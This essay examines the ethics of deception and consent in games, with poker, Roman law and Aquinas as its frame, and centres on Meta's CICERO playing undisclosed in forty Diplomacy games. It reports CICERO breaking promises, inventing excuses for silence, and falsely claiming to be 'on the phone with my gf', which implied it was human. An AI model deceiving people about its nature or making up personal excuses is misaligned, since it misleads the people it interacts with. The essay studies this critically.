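# Undisclosed AI players and the limits of consent to deception in games

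## What players agree to when a game allows deception

In poker, players bet on hands that their opponents cannot see, and misleading opponents is part of playing well. A player who bluffs by raising on a weak hand, hoping that someone with a better one will fold, wrongs nobody, but a player who marks the cards or secretly takes instructions from a computer wrongs the others. All three are trying to win money by giving opponents a false picture. The usual explanation for why only the last two are wrong is that the players agreed to bluffing when they sat down, but not to marked cards or hidden help.

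Computer programs now play games that allow deception, sometimes under names that don't reveal they are machines. Meta's program CICERO did this in forty anonymous online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and can break their promises. A player who has agreed to be bluffed may or may not have agreed to be misled about whether an opponent is human. Answering that question requires an account of what consent covers and of why deceiving people is wrong. On the second point, the Catholic moral tradition is a demanding test because its main authorities hold that every lie is a sin.

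### Play and the conditions of play

Deception in games can concern the play itself, such as a player's cards, plans or promises, or the conditions of play, meaning who is playing, with what help and under what rules. A bluff is a deceptive move or statement of a kind that the game's rules allow and its players expect. Opponents can respond within the game by calling the bet, remembering how the bluffer played last time, or bluffing back. They have no such response to a marked deck, because they are working out their odds as if the deck were unmarked.

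A recent American prosecution is an example of alleged deception about the conditions. In *31 Defendants, Including Members and Associates of Organized Crime Families* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York alleged that a group rigged poker games with altered shuffling machines. The machines read the deck and worked out which player would hold the winning hand. An accomplice elsewhere received the result and phoned it to a player at the table, who passed it on by touching certain chips. Prosecutors said the victims lost at least $7 million. The charges are not findings, but if they are true, the victims had agreed to play people who would try to fool them about their cards, but their opponents already knew who would win the hand.

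It is not always clear which deceptions players have agreed to. A strong player who fumbles with the chips to pass for a beginner deceives the other players about who they are playing against, but many regulars would probably consider that part of the game.

### Consent and its scope

Consent releases another person from a duty. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of lending a car: the owner's agreement removes the borrower's duty not to take it, though taking it may still be wrong for another reason, such as the trouble it causes the owner's family. Philosophers debate how informed, free and competent a person must be for their agreement to have this effect (Dougherty 2021, *Consent*). *Honour among thieves*, an essay on the ethics of poker in The Philosophers' Magazine, discusses competence through the case of a rich man who announces that he means to get drunk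 and play until his money or everyone else's is gone. The essay concludes that playing him once he is drunk is wrong because he can no longer make an informed decision to continue, but notes that most poker players disagree because he chose to drink.

Consent also has a scope, which *The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) defines as the range of actions that people permit by giving consent. Roman lawyers applied the idea to sport. The Digest, a sixth-century collection of legal opinions translated into English in Scott's *The Digest or Pandects* (1932), includes the jurist Ulpian's opinion that the statute on wrongful damage does not apply to deaths in public wrestling and boxing matches, because the fighters act for renown and courage and without intent to injure. The statute does apply when one fighter wounds another who is withdrawing from the fight. The poker essay makes the same point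 about modern boxers, who may hit each other during the rounds but not between them.

Ignorance of something essential can void consent. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, imagine a woman who asks a man for fifty dollars for child refugees, intending to keep it. He gives it willingly, but she knows he would refuse if he knew the truth, and she uses the lie to control his decision much as a blackmailer would use a threat. Silence can also control a decision when it implies something false, as when a doctor lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one.

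Bromwich and Millum write about sex and medicine, and their account needs one adjustment for poker, because a good bluff also controls an opponent's decision. A bluff controls whether the opponent calls a bet, and the opponent agreed to let other players manipulate that decision by joining the game. The cheat with the marked deck manipulates the decision to join, which no earlier agreement allowed him to do.

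Roman law also supplied the maxim *volenti non fit iniuria* ("no injustice is done to a willing person"), which moralists still quote. It goes back to Ulpian's remark about a son who agrees to be sold. The son cannot sue, because he consented, but his father still can. One person's consent therefore does not remove other people's claims, which matters in a game with several players.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, defended the same conclusion in the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether we can suffer injustice willingly?* He argued that, properly speaking, people suffer only what goes against their will, because to the extent that they will something, they are themselves a source of it. A buyer who willingly pays more than a thing is worth therefore suffers no injustice, even if the seller meant to commit one. The argument covers only what the buyer wills, and nobody wills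 a feature of a bargain that the other side has hidden. Aquinas also thought that an act could be wrong even if the person it affected was willing. In his view, a man who kills himself does himself no injustice but wrongs the state and God. *The Volenti Maxim* (Schaber, 2020) similarly argues that valid consent releases others only from duties that depend on consent, so someone who breaks any other duty wrongs even the person who agreed.

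### Three readings of a player's consent

A player's agreement can be read in three ways. On the rules reading, it covers whatever the rules do not forbid. On the expectations reading, it covers whatever a competent player of the game expects. On the acceptance reading, it covers whatever this particular player would have accepted if asked beforehand.

A hand from the poker essay shows how these readings differ. A player known as Mountain Mike holds four twos. His opponent, The-G, bets everything on the last round, and Mike calls, which ends the betting. Before showing his cards, The-G shouts that he has four aces. Mike throws his hand away, which forfeits the pot, and The-G then turns over a seven and a six. Under casino rules a hand lasts until a player folds or both hands lie face up, so the rules reading allows the shout. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, players themselves think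 the time for deception ends with the call, and the evidence is that bluffers usually concede as soon as they are called. The expectations reading therefore rules out the shout, even though players ordinarily bluff about their cards. The acceptance reading depends on the individual player. Mike, whom five people had to drag to the ground, would have refused. A player who enjoys that sort of needling might have agreed to it in advance, and he would then have consented to the lie even though players generally don't expect it.

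The rules reading offers certainty, but it makes consent depend on what the drafters happened to foresee. At the end of the 2024 main event of the World Series of Poker, the best-known poker tournament, a supporter of one finalist had a laptop at the edge of the playing area. It is unclear what the laptop displayed. Card Player's *Contracts and Poker* supposed for the sake of argument that it was advice from poker software, and noted that the rule then in force banned such tools only "while involved in a hand". Card Player reported that the organisers' later rules forbid spectators to give players live assistance. In Card Player's *Why Does The World Series Of Poker Have Such Detailed Rules?*, the law professor Scott Burnham describes a tournament that tends to write rules after problems arise, and players who attest that they accept the rules but mostly do not read them. One rule lets officials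 balance the technical meaning of the others against fairness, so an act is not permitted merely because no rule forbids it.

The acceptance reading respects the individual but makes consent fragile. It resembles an earlier account of Dougherty's, on which consent covers an event only if the person would still be happy to go along with it knowing all its features. Dougherty himself raised an awkward case for that account. A woman lets a friend store antique skis in her basement. Neither of them knows that Stalin once owned the skis, and she would have refused if she had known. On that account, her consent is invalid. Bromwich and Millum object that people would then have to search for every fact that might put the other party off. They hold that her consent is valid because the friend knew no more than she did and could not use the fact to control her. A poker deck with an unnoticed printing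 flaw would be a parallel case. On their view, the flaw doesn't invalidate anyone's consent until a player notices it and exploits the others' ignorance.

Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* describes a disagreement among philosophers over whether the scope of consent depends on what a person intends to permit or on what convention takes the agreement to cover. Dougherty's book ties scope to the evidence that bears on how to interpret the consent, which is closest to the expectations reading. That reading suits most disputes at the table, but expectations change. Once online players assume that some of their opponents are programs, then under this reading their consent will begin to cover programs, whether or not they like it.

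The common defence of bluffing also rests on expectations. Albert Carr, whom the Theology of Work Project quotes critically, observed that poker calls for distrust of the other players and that nobody thinks worse of the game for it. He then argued that bluffing is equally acceptable in business. In *The Moral Poker Face*, McBain (2003) rejects a similar argument by László Mérő that bluffing is permissible in everyday life. McBain replies that poker players know bluffing is part of the game, while people in everyday situations lack this knowledge. Bluffing in poker is therefore excused partly because every player knows to expect it.

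Yorke, in *Deceit in Games*, finds nothing wrong with hiding one's intentions but regards bluffing as suspect and lying as wrong even inside a game. He therefore considers winning at Diplomacy an "evil achievement". He argues partly that lying works in Diplomacy because few people expect anyone to behave immorally over something trivial. That may be true of a first game among friends, but it is much less plausible of experienced players, who know that lying is common in Diplomacy.

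### A tradition that forbids every lie

Yorke's severity has a long history in Christian thought. Augustine, later bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa, wrote in *On Lying* (around 395) that a liar has one thing in his mind and expresses another, in words or other signs, and so has a double heart. He found it hard to settle whether a lie also requires the will to deceive, and he tested the question on two men who each speak to a traveller who distrusts them. One falsely says that the road is free of robbers, so that the traveller will disbelieve him and stay away. The other wants the traveller to walk into the robbers, so he truthfully warns of them, expecting to be disbelieved. Which man lied depends on the definition of lying, and Augustine considered several without choosing one.

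Aquinas did choose, and in the question *Lying* of the *Summa* he defined a lie by the will to state what is false. He held that the wish to deceive completes a lie but is not essential to it. By this definition, the man who falsely calls the road safe has lied, despite his good intentions. The man who sends the traveller to the robbers has not lied, although he has done something much worse.

Aquinas sorted lies by their purpose into harmful, helpful and joking ones. A lie meant to damage a neighbour's person, wealth or reputation is a mortal sin, one that destroys the soul's union with God. Helpful and joking lies are normally venial, or lesser, sins. Aquinas considered every lie a sin because words are by nature signs of thought, and it is a disorder to use them to signify what one does not think. He allowed no exception even to save a life, but he did permit prudently hiding the truth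 without making a false statement.

Jokes were already a hard case for this scheme. Augustine set them aside at the start of his treatise, writing that they have never counted as lies because the speaker's tone and mood make it evident that he means no deceit. Aquinas was stricter, holding that a joking lie is deceptive by the kind of act it is, even when the speaker wants to deceive nobody and nobody is deceived. The textbooks of moral theology from which later priests learned to judge cases were closer to Augustine. T. Slater, summarising their teaching in an article republished as Catholic Answers' *Lying* (2020), held that what a person says obviously in jest cannot be a lie. He added that place, time, person and manner form part of any statement. A prisoner who pleads "not guilty" does not lie even if he did the deed, since everyone in court knows what the plea means. A speaker is not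 excused by a meaning known only to himself, a device the Holy See condemned in 1679.

Current Church teaching keeps the prohibition but words it differently. The Catechism of the Catholic Church defines a lie as speaking a falsehood with the intention of deceiving. In *Playing cards and deception, bluffing, lying*, the priest T. Ferguson applied this definition to Cockroach Poker, in which a player passes a card face down and names the creature on it, truly or falsely. He saw no sin in this because all the players know that deception is part of the game, and he doubted that any real intent to deceive remained. His conclusion is easier to accept than his doubt about intent, since a player who says "frog" over a cockroach plainly hopes the other player will believe it.

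Bluffing is a hard case for this tradition because it resembles a joke in its setting and a harmful lie in its aim. Unlike a joke, a bluff fails if the opponent recognizes it, and in a game for money the bluffer wants the opponent's stake. Because the opponent agreed to risk that money, the maxim about the willing can answer the charge of injustice, but not the charge of lying. Aquinas held that a lie is wrong regardless of the damage it does, and Catholic Answers describes truthfulness as something people owe first to their own rational nature. In Schaber's terms, that duty does not depend on anyone else's consent.

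An opponent's agreement can therefore help the bluffer only by changing what the words or gestures mean, so that they no longer count as an assertion, which is an utterance the speaker presents as what they believe. This is fairly easy to argue for a silent raise. One reader who replied to Ferguson thought that a raise only sets the price of seeing the cards and makes no claim about them. It is harder to argue for a false sentence spoken across the table, and modern followers of Aquinas still disagree about that case. On Slater's account of circumstances, a game could change the meaning of such a sentence only if the listener was able to recognise it as a move.

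## CICERO in forty anonymous Diplomacy games

Diplomacy players agree to an unusual amount of deception. Seven people each control one of the European powers of 1901 and compete for 34 supply centres, regions that each let their owner keep one army or fleet. The first player to hold 18 wins. Two units of equal strength block each other, so taking a region usually requires support from another unit, which often belongs to another player. Before each move, the players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. No agreement is binding, and Meta AI tells newcomers that players can misrepresent their plans and double-deal.

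### How CICERO plans and talks

Meta's researchers built CICERO to play Diplomacy with people in ordinary English. Programs had already beaten experts at Go and poker after playing huge numbers of games against copies of themselves. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explained in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that this method falls short there, because a program that has only played its own copies can settle into habits that human allies do not share. They therefore joined a planner to a language model and trained both partly on human games.

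The language model learned from text on the internet and then from 12.9 million messages that people had sent on webDiplomacy, a website for playing the game. The planner predicts what every player will do in the current turn. It assumes that each player picks the policy (a probability for each possible set of orders) with the highest value of

U = u − λD

where u is the player's expected score and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy departs from what a human in that position would probably do. A large λ keeps the prediction close to human habits, and a small one lets it follow the score. Conversation affects the plan because the estimate of human habits takes in the messages so far as well as the board. In one test position CICERO, playing France, offered England a truce. When England accepted, the planner put the chance of an English withdrawal at 85 percent.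 When England replied with hostility, it put the chance of an attack at about 90 percent.

The planner uses these predictions to pick an intent, a set of orders for CICERO and the player it is about to address. The language model writes several messages to fit the intent, and filters remove any that make no sense, contradict the plan or would weaken CICERO's position.

CICERO's messages about its own plans were mostly true when it sent them, since the intent contains the orders it is planning to give. It could still break its word, because it recalculated the plan after every message and played the latest version. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who worked on the project, as recalling that when every honest message would have hurt CICERO's position, the filters rejected them all and it sent nothing. It would then often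 open the next round by apologising that it had not seen the other player's message in time. Zijlstra presumed that it had learned this from people, who often write such things after a silence. Opponents often took the move for an understandable mistake and kept cooperating.

### The trial

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, CICERO played forty games in a webDiplomacy league for fast play, where each round of negotiation lasted five minutes and a game took about two hours. It played against 82 human opponents, two of whom it met in eleven games each. It sent 5,277 messages, or about 130 a game. It sent and received an average of 292 messages a game in total.

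The games stopped at the end of the game year 1908. Unless someone had won outright, the players split the score in proportion to the square of their supply centre counts. With seven players, the average share was 14.3 percent. CICERO averaged 25.8 percent, and its six opponents averaged 12.4 percent each. It ranked tenth of 83 participants by average score, although six of the nine above it had played only one game. Among the 19 participants who played at least five games, it ranked second. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

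Retellings of the trial differ on whether anyone suspected a bot. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, no in-game message showed that a player believed CICERO was an AI. One player mentioned a suspicion in the chat after a game, but this did not lead the other players in the league to identify CICERO. Others may have had doubts they didn't share. The researchers suspected that the pace of the league made CICERO's mistakes less noticeable, because people also contradict themselves when they have five minutes to hold six conversations.

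### Why the researchers did not tell the players

Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) write in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that webDiplomacy notifies its users that it takes part in AI research and that certain game modes let them play against AI agents. The researchers did not explicitly tell the players in these forty games that one of their opponents was an AI, and they give two reasons for this.

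The CICERO team wanted to see how well the program could pass as a human in a "blind" setting. They also expected disclosure to interfere with a fair evaluation, because people treat conversational programs differently from other people and success in Diplomacy depends on others' cooperation. Players who knew about the bot would try to work out which power it controlled, and would then favour it or turn on it, especially in a study that compared it with humans. In the team's earlier experiments with a version of the game in which players could not talk, several players said they had tried to find the bot in order to attack it, though they often could not tell it from the others.

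After the experiments ended, the researchers told all the participants that they had played with an AI. They asked players for consent to publish their conversations and offered ways to contact the team directly. Brown and colleagues also discuss the danger of manipulative chatbots in the supplement, where they list laws requiring bots to identify themselves in commercial or political uses as an existing safeguard. A board-game league is neither a commercial nor a political use, and the EU's broader disclosure rule had not yet become law.

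Of the two aims, only passing as human required players to hold a false belief. CICERO's strength could have been measured just as fairly if players had never thought about who was behind each power. Aquinas's permission to hide the truth prudently suits the aim of measuring strength much better than the aim of passing as human. CICERO also went beyond silence, once telling an opponent that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

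### The argument from anonymity

Players in the league could not see one another's usernames during a game, so all of them had agreed to negotiate with strangers. This anonymity keeps reputations and friendships out of the game. webDiplomacy's *Rulebook* also bars people from playing public games with friends, or joining a game already intending to ally with or attack someone they have played before. A defender of the trial could argue that attacking a power just because a bot controls it is similar, since the attack has nothing to do with how the bot has played. Hiding that CICERO was a bot would then serve the same purpose as hiding usernames.

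Anonymity ordinarily hides which person is playing, and everyone still assumes that it is a person. Authors who submit a paper to anonymous peer review agree not to learn which expert reads it, but they would still object if no expert read it. Organisers of online games also treat anonymity and the use of AI as separate matters. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development ran a contest in Secret Hitler, a party game in which players lie about which side they are on. Under its *Gameplay Rules*, contestants know each other only by seat number, but bots and AI are banned and contestants must write their messages themselves.

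Diplomacy sites also regulate who may play the seven powers. Backstabbr's *Site Rules* forbid one person from controlling two positions in the same game. On webDiplomacy, friends may play together only in private games, and they must make sure beforehand that every player knows they are friends. Players on these sites have agreed to play without knowing their opponents' names, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to know nothing else about them.

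The researchers have a better argument in the site's general notice, which at least mentioned AI. One blogger, in *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed*, read the terms of service as warning players that they might meet an automated agent. Brown and colleagues describe a narrower notice, about AI opponents in certain game modes. At least one of those modes was clearly labelled. In *France vs Austria Bot Challenge*, a Facebook researcher told forum members that anyone who launched a bot game of that type would be playing the company's bot. People who read that some modes contain bots will naturally conclude that the others do not. webDiplomacy also announced plans for bots to submit orders for players who had abandoned a game, so a bot could enter an ordinary game, but only as a replacement.

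### What disclosure would have changed

The researchers had good reason to think that disclosure would bias the result, since players in the earlier experiments had hunted for the bot. But this also counts against them, because if knowing about the bot would have changed how players acted, then its presence mattered to those players, and the researchers did not tell them for that reason. This comes close to the control through ignorance that Bromwich and Millum object to.

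Even players with no prejudice against machines could have used the knowledge that they faced a program. A person in a five-minute round has to ration attention among six conversations, so a quick and careful reply is a sign of interest. Meta ran CICERO's six conversations in parallel, with a separate machine for each opponent and one more to update its orders, so its prompt replies showed no special interest in anyone. The apology for not seeing a message in time worked because people do miss messages. CICERO also chose its messages only for their effect on the current turn, whereas a human ally might consider their effect on the relationship over the rest of the game. Players who knew they faced a program would not have known all this, but they would have had reason to wonder about it.

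A defender can reply that all these facts concern how to play, and that players always lack some information they would like to have. Players in an anonymous league aren't told whether an opponent is a former champion or is drunk. The earlier experiments show that people play differently when they know about a bot, but not that they refuse to play. On this view, hiding the bot was more like bluffing than marking the cards. The reply is fair as far as tactics go, and it makes the trial much less serious than the rigged poker games. But we don't know whether some of the 82 would have stayed out of the league, because the researchers never gave them the choice.

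The stakes were low. Players on webDiplomacy bet points, and the site tops up anyone who drops below 100. CICERO took some of the score that its opponents would otherwise have shared, and it won a tournament that a human would otherwise have won, but any strong newcomer would have done the same.

The players mainly gave their time. The forty games took 72 hours, so CICERO's six opponents in each game contributed about 430 hours in total. The previous winter, Meta had openly recruited players at about $15 an hour to test a bot that did not talk, according to the forum thread *Paid Tournament Through Meta, Signups Open*. At that rate, the league's players did roughly $6,500 worth of testing. Most of them would probably have spent those hours playing Diplomacy anyway, so it is hard to call this a loss, but they were unknowingly helping a company with its research.

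### Three answers about consent

The rules reading favours the researchers. webDiplomacy tells players that lying is fine unless it makes unnecessary work for the moderators, and none of its ten site rules mentions AI players. It forbids a few lies, such as falsely claiming that the software garbled a player's orders, on the grounds that moderators would waste time looking for the bug. CICERO may have broken the rule that limits each player to one account, since Bakhtin and colleagues refer to its accounts in the plural, but the site supported the research and could presumably make an exception. But webDiplomacy also warns players not to treat a gap in the rules as permission, and says that moderators can stop people from ruining the site for others even where no specific rule applies.

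On the expectations reading, the players did not consent. In August 2022, a competent player had no reason to expect a program that could negotiate. CICERO was the first to reach human level in the full game, and the strongest earlier programs played only the version without negotiation. To anyone who knew this, a fluent conversation was evidence of a human opponent. The near absence of suspicion over forty games suggests that most players saw it that way. This answer holds for 2022, but people who join an anonymous game with text chat today have far more reason to wonder whether an opponent is a program.

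The acceptance reading would require asking each of the 82 opponents what they would have said beforehand. Forum members disagreed about Meta's presence on the site. In the recruitment thread, one called it "awesome" and another asked, perhaps half-jokingly, whether any site would remain safe from the company. Some of the league's players would surely have been glad to play CICERO, and others might have declined.

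The consent that the researchers later requested cannot fill this gap. It concerned the publication of conversations, and a player could be happy to have a conversation published but still resent how it came about. It also came too late to permit what had already happened. If the car owner in Renzo's example learns that a neighbour has already taken the car and says no harm was done, the owner is forgiving the neighbour for taking it without permission.

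### Deception with debriefing

Some studies would fail if the subjects knew everything in advance. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists may deceive participants if the study's expected value justifies it and no effective non-deceptive method is feasible. They may not do so if they expect the study to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

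The United States also has federal regulations on research with human subjects, known as the Common Rule. They allow an ethics board to waive informed consent when a study carries no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must give subjects relevant information afterwards. The Common Rule mainly governs research with federal support, and Meta paid for all of the work on CICERO, so these standards are more useful here as a benchmark than as a legal test.

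The trial posed little risk to players. The games were short and played for points, software removed identifying details from players' messages before CICERO received them, and filters caught most of its offensive language. The researchers also debriefed everyone, but only after the trial had ended. Someone who played in August could have gone almost eight weeks without knowing that CICERO was an AI and played against it several more times. Under their code, psychologists may wait that long, but should preferably explain the deception as soon as each person's participation ends. Players could opt out of having their conversations published. Brown and colleagues do not mention any offer to remove a player's games from the results, and they rank all 82 opponents without naming them.

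The deception was necessary to test whether CICERO could pass unnoticed among unsuspecting people, but not to measure how well it played. For that, the researchers could have asked the league's players in advance whether they would accept a season in which some opponents might be programs, and then entered CICERO only in games among those who agreed. The blog post on the trial suggested repeating it with an explicit alert, and *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) later reported games between CICERO and people who knew about it.

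Warned players would have looked for the bot, which would have distorted the games somewhat. They might not have found it. Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's developers, told the blogger that in internal games it was sometimes surprisingly hard to spot, even for people who knew which clues to look for. But false accusations would have distorted the games too. A warning would therefore have made the experiment less precise, and the researchers avoided this by not telling the players about the bot.

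The largest gap in the published account is that neither the article nor the supplement mentions an independent review, although several members of the team also had university posts. A review may have taken place and not been reported. The Common Rule has a board decide whether a study justifies misleading people, because researchers who want to run the study are badly placed to judge that themselves.

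Even a trial that met all these conditions would not show that the players had consented. A board that waives consent accepts that the subjects have not given it, and relies on the low risk and the value of the research. Under one provision of the Common Rule, researchers can skip most of the usual requirements for certain harmless behavioural studies, but they may mislead subjects about the study only if the subjects have agreed beforehand to be misled. A league player who had signed such an agreement would have had no more reason to complain about a hidden bot than a poker player has to complain about a bluff.

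## CICERO's message about being on the phone with a girlfriend

During one of CICERO's Diplomacy games, the computers it ran on failed for ten minutes. When it returned, a human player asked where it had been. CICERO replied, "I am on the phone with my gf." Emily Dinan, one of its developers, reported the exchange on social media in 2022.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people, calls the message a "bald-faced lie". It suggests that the lie may have helped CICERO, because the player might trust a human with a girlfriend more than a machine. This is conjecture about how one player reacted, but the message was at least something a human opponent might say.

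Meta replied to the survey in a statement quoted in AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024). The company did not contest the claim that CICERO had deceived people. It called CICERO "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to use the research in its products. AFP quoted nothing from Meta about the phone call.

The survey lists the message alongside promises that CICERO broke. Diplomacy players consent to broken promises, but it is much less clear that they consent to an AI claiming to be on the phone with a girlfriend.

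### A broken promise and a false excuse

In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England. It then told England it would support an English move from the North Sea into Belgium. Once England believed this, CICERO reported back to Germany, and at the end of the turn it attacked England in Belgium. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because CICERO planned the betrayal with Germany before making its offer to England.

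CICERO revised its plan after every message, so the plan may still have included support for England when CICERO made the offer. The order of the conversations supports Park and colleagues' account, but only a record of CICERO's plan at each step could settle the question.

The English player had little to complain about. Every player knew that promises were not binding. England could have asked Germany about the offer or kept a unit back in case it was false. The deception also ended that turn, when the attack appeared on the board.

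The phone message had nothing to do with orders, and no later turn would have exposed it as false. The intents that Bakhtin and colleagues describe contain only orders for the board, so the language model, not CICERO's planner, must have made up the phone call and the girlfriend. According to Brown and colleagues, the model's input included the conversation so far and the number of seconds since the last message. Given a long gap and a question about it, the model produced the kind of answer people give.

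The researchers knew that the model was prone to what they call "hallucinations about personal life". These occurred because players often chat about their lives and the program had no facts of its own to draw on. To make these messages rarer, the researchers blocked roughly 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet".

### Whether the message was a move in the game

The message implied that its sender had been on the phone, had a girlfriend, and was human. A human player could have sent the same message when only the last of these was true.

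Suppose a man playing France spends ten minutes plotting with Germany and then tells England that his girlfriend called. In Diplomacy, an ally who stops writing may be negotiating with someone else, so a good excuse protects the alliance. Experienced players would treat the excuse as cautiously as a promise of support, and they could test it by asking Germany whether France had been writing to him. Seen this way, the excuse is table talk, a bluff about how he spent his time.

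The argument against this is that Diplomacy players consent to deception only about a limited subject. Meta's *AI Gameplay* describes permission to deceive about plans, which does not cover a phone call. The player may also have had a practical reason for asking. When someone abandons a game, their units stop defending themselves, which changes everyone's position, so people often ask "where were you?" just to find out whether the other person is still playing.

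A human's false excuse is therefore a borderline case, but CICERO's is harder to defend because it also supported the belief that the sender was human. If the player had checked the phone story with the other opponents, they would have confirmed that CICERO had gone silent, since the failure cut it off from all six of them at once. Nothing in the game would have prompted the player to ask whether the sender was human.

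That belief affects how people play. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports that, in 24 games observed over about 200 hours, people lied to CICERO more once they recognised it as an AI. This suggests that players are somewhat more honest with opponents they take to be human, so a message that keeps up this impression could help CICERO win. But that alone doesn't make the message a move in the game, since marked cards also help a player win.

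USC Viterbi also reports that CICERO succeeded mainly through strategy and was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players, so the phone message was not typical of how it won.

### Aquinas on the parts of a lie

In *Lying*, Aquinas distinguishes three kinds of falsity that usually occur together when someone lies. A statement has material falsity if it is false, formal falsity if the speaker wills to say something false, and effective falsity if the speaker wants to deceive somebody. Only formal falsity makes a statement a lie.

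For Aquinas, a lie requires the intention to say something false, but the statement need not actually be false, and the speaker need not wish to deceive anyone. Someone who tells a colleague that it is sunny, not knowing that it has begun to drizzle, says something false without lying. But a person who means to say something false has lied even if the statement happens to be true, because a moral act takes its character from what the person wills. Aquinas compares a lie told without any hope or wish that it will be believed to a heavy object that somebody is holding up, which is still heavy although it is not falling.

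Austriaco (2025), in *Not Every Deliberately Willed Spoken Falsehood Is a Lie*, restates this in terms of Aristotle's four causes, which explain a thing by its maker, its matter, its form and its end. In a lie, the maker is the liar, the matter is the falsehood, the form is the will to speak against one's own mind, and the end is deceiving the listener. For Aristotle and Aquinas, the form determines what kind of thing something is, so something can be a lie without the aim of deceiving.

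This definition does not include harm. Aquinas argues that every lie misuses words, and adds that an act is good only if it is right in every respect, so a single defect makes it bad. A good purpose therefore cannot justify a lie, just as a wish to give alms cannot justify stealing the money.

Harm does affect how serious a lie is. Aquinas counts a lie as a mortal sin if it is meant to injure someone, concerns God, or gives someone a false belief about something important to their good, such as knowledge or morals. A lie about a particular fact that makes no difference to the listener is not mortal in itself. Whether an opponent is on the phone is that sort of fact. Whether the opponent is human matters more, but in a game played for points, a false belief about that is still far from a serious injury.

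On the same analysis, the phone message differs from many broken promises because it was false from the start. Aquinas holds that people who promise something they intend to do are not lying, even if they later fail to do it. Their fault is unfaithfulness, which a change in circumstances can excuse, because promises assume that conditions will stay the same. An ally who sincerely offers support and then learns that the other player is about to attack may have a good excuse for withdrawing it.

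### Why Thomists disagree about games

Aquinas held that even joking lies are lies. In a passage that Austriaco quotes, Aquinas allows soldiers to hide their plans from the enemy but forbids them to deceive the enemy by saying something false or breaking a promise. If lying is wrong even in war, it seems odd to permit it in a board game about war.

A defender of bluffing can answer that enemies in war have not agreed to lie to each other for sport, and can also find some support in Aquinas's text. Quoting Augustine, Aquinas held that figures of speech are not lies, because a figurative statement states whatever its hearers ought to understand by it. If the meaning of a sentence depends partly on how its hearers ought to take it, an agreement to play a bluffing game might change what a sentence means. But Aquinas makes this point to distinguish figures of speech from joking lies, so his followers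 have to decide which of the two a false statement in a game resembles.

They also disagree about what makes lying wrong. Many read Aquinas as arguing that a lie frustrates the natural purpose of speech. Tollefsen, in *Lying and Christian Ethics*, considers this a misunderstanding and argues that Aquinas is concerned with two goods that every lie damages, the liar's integrity and community with other people. A Thomist who starts from the purpose of speech will ask whether speech has a different purpose in a game, while one who starts from integrity and community will ask whether the players still present themselves falsely to one another.

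### Austriaco and the change of context

Austriaco, a Dominican friar, argues that speech has many natural purposes. He relies on the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who studied what people do with words besides describing things, such as greeting, promising and apologising. A doctor who asks a patient "How are you doing today?" wants information, and a patient who falsely claims to feel sick is lying. The same words said to a colleague in the corridor are a greeting, and a colleague who feels ill can answer "well" without lying. On this account, a lie is a defective assertion, so a false sentence that is not an assertion cannot be a lie.

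Austriaco applies this to Balderdash, a party game in which players invent convincing definitions for rare words. Because all the players know that the others are making things up, he holds that their definitions are attempts to win, which can succeed or fail, rather than true or false statements of what they believe.

He adds that the context can change during a conversation. A basketball coach who exaggerates his team's abilities before a big game is encouraging the players, not lying to them. But if a player interrupts to ask the score of their last victory, the coach must give the real score. Players in a bluffing game can also ask one another a sincere question and expect a true answer.

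On this view, how to judge CICERO's reply depends on what the player was asking. If a suspicious rival was asking whether France had been plotting, the excuse could be table talk and therefore not a lie. If the player only wanted to know what had happened, the question resembled the one about the score, and a person who gave CICERO's answer would have lied. The short exchange that Park and colleagues reproduce does not show which the player meant.

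Austriaco's examples also suggest that the reply could have been a courtesy. He describes a convention in Asian societies where guests always call the hostess's food delicious, whatever it tastes like. Excuses for being late can work similarly, and few people would investigate "sorry, I got held up". CICERO's reply is harder to excuse as a courtesy because it included a specific and unnecessary detail about a relationship.

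Even if the excuse was table talk, Austriaco's account does not cover the implied claim to be human, because he requires both sides to know the context in which they are speaking. The player knew this was a game of Diplomacy, but not that it was also a test of whether a machine could pass for a person. If the players had known about the test, they could have treated talk of a girlfriend as a move in it.

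His account also faces a more general difficulty, because Diplomacy is not much like Balderdash. Balderdash players never need to rely on each other's definitions, but Diplomacy players can accomplish little unless they sometimes tell each other their real plans and are believed. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* reports that honesty is much more common in high-level play, where it makes longer and more complex alliances possible. If nothing said in the game were an assertion, a player could not sincerely offer an alliance. More plausibly, Diplomacy players make real assertions, which their listeners have agreed to treat with suspicion.

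### Skalko, Tollefsen and Clem

John Skalko raises a similar objection to theories that say a statement is not an assertion whenever nobody expects the truth. In *Disordered Actions* (2019), he discusses a householder who tells Nazi officers that there are no Jews in the house. Some philosophers hold that this is not a lie, because the officers cannot reasonably expect to hear the truth. Skalko replies that the householder then could not tell them the truth either, which seems absurd. Austriaco answers that the context can change within a conversation, so the householder would be lying if she gave an officer the wrong time.

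Skalko accepts that people use speech for many purposes but holds that its first purpose is to convey what is in the speaker's mind. Someone may speak to encourage a friend, for example, if the encouragement is sincere. By this standard, a person who sent the phone message would have lied even if the message was table talk, and so would a player who promised support without meaning to give it. Austriaco expects Skalko to reject his treatment of games for this reason.

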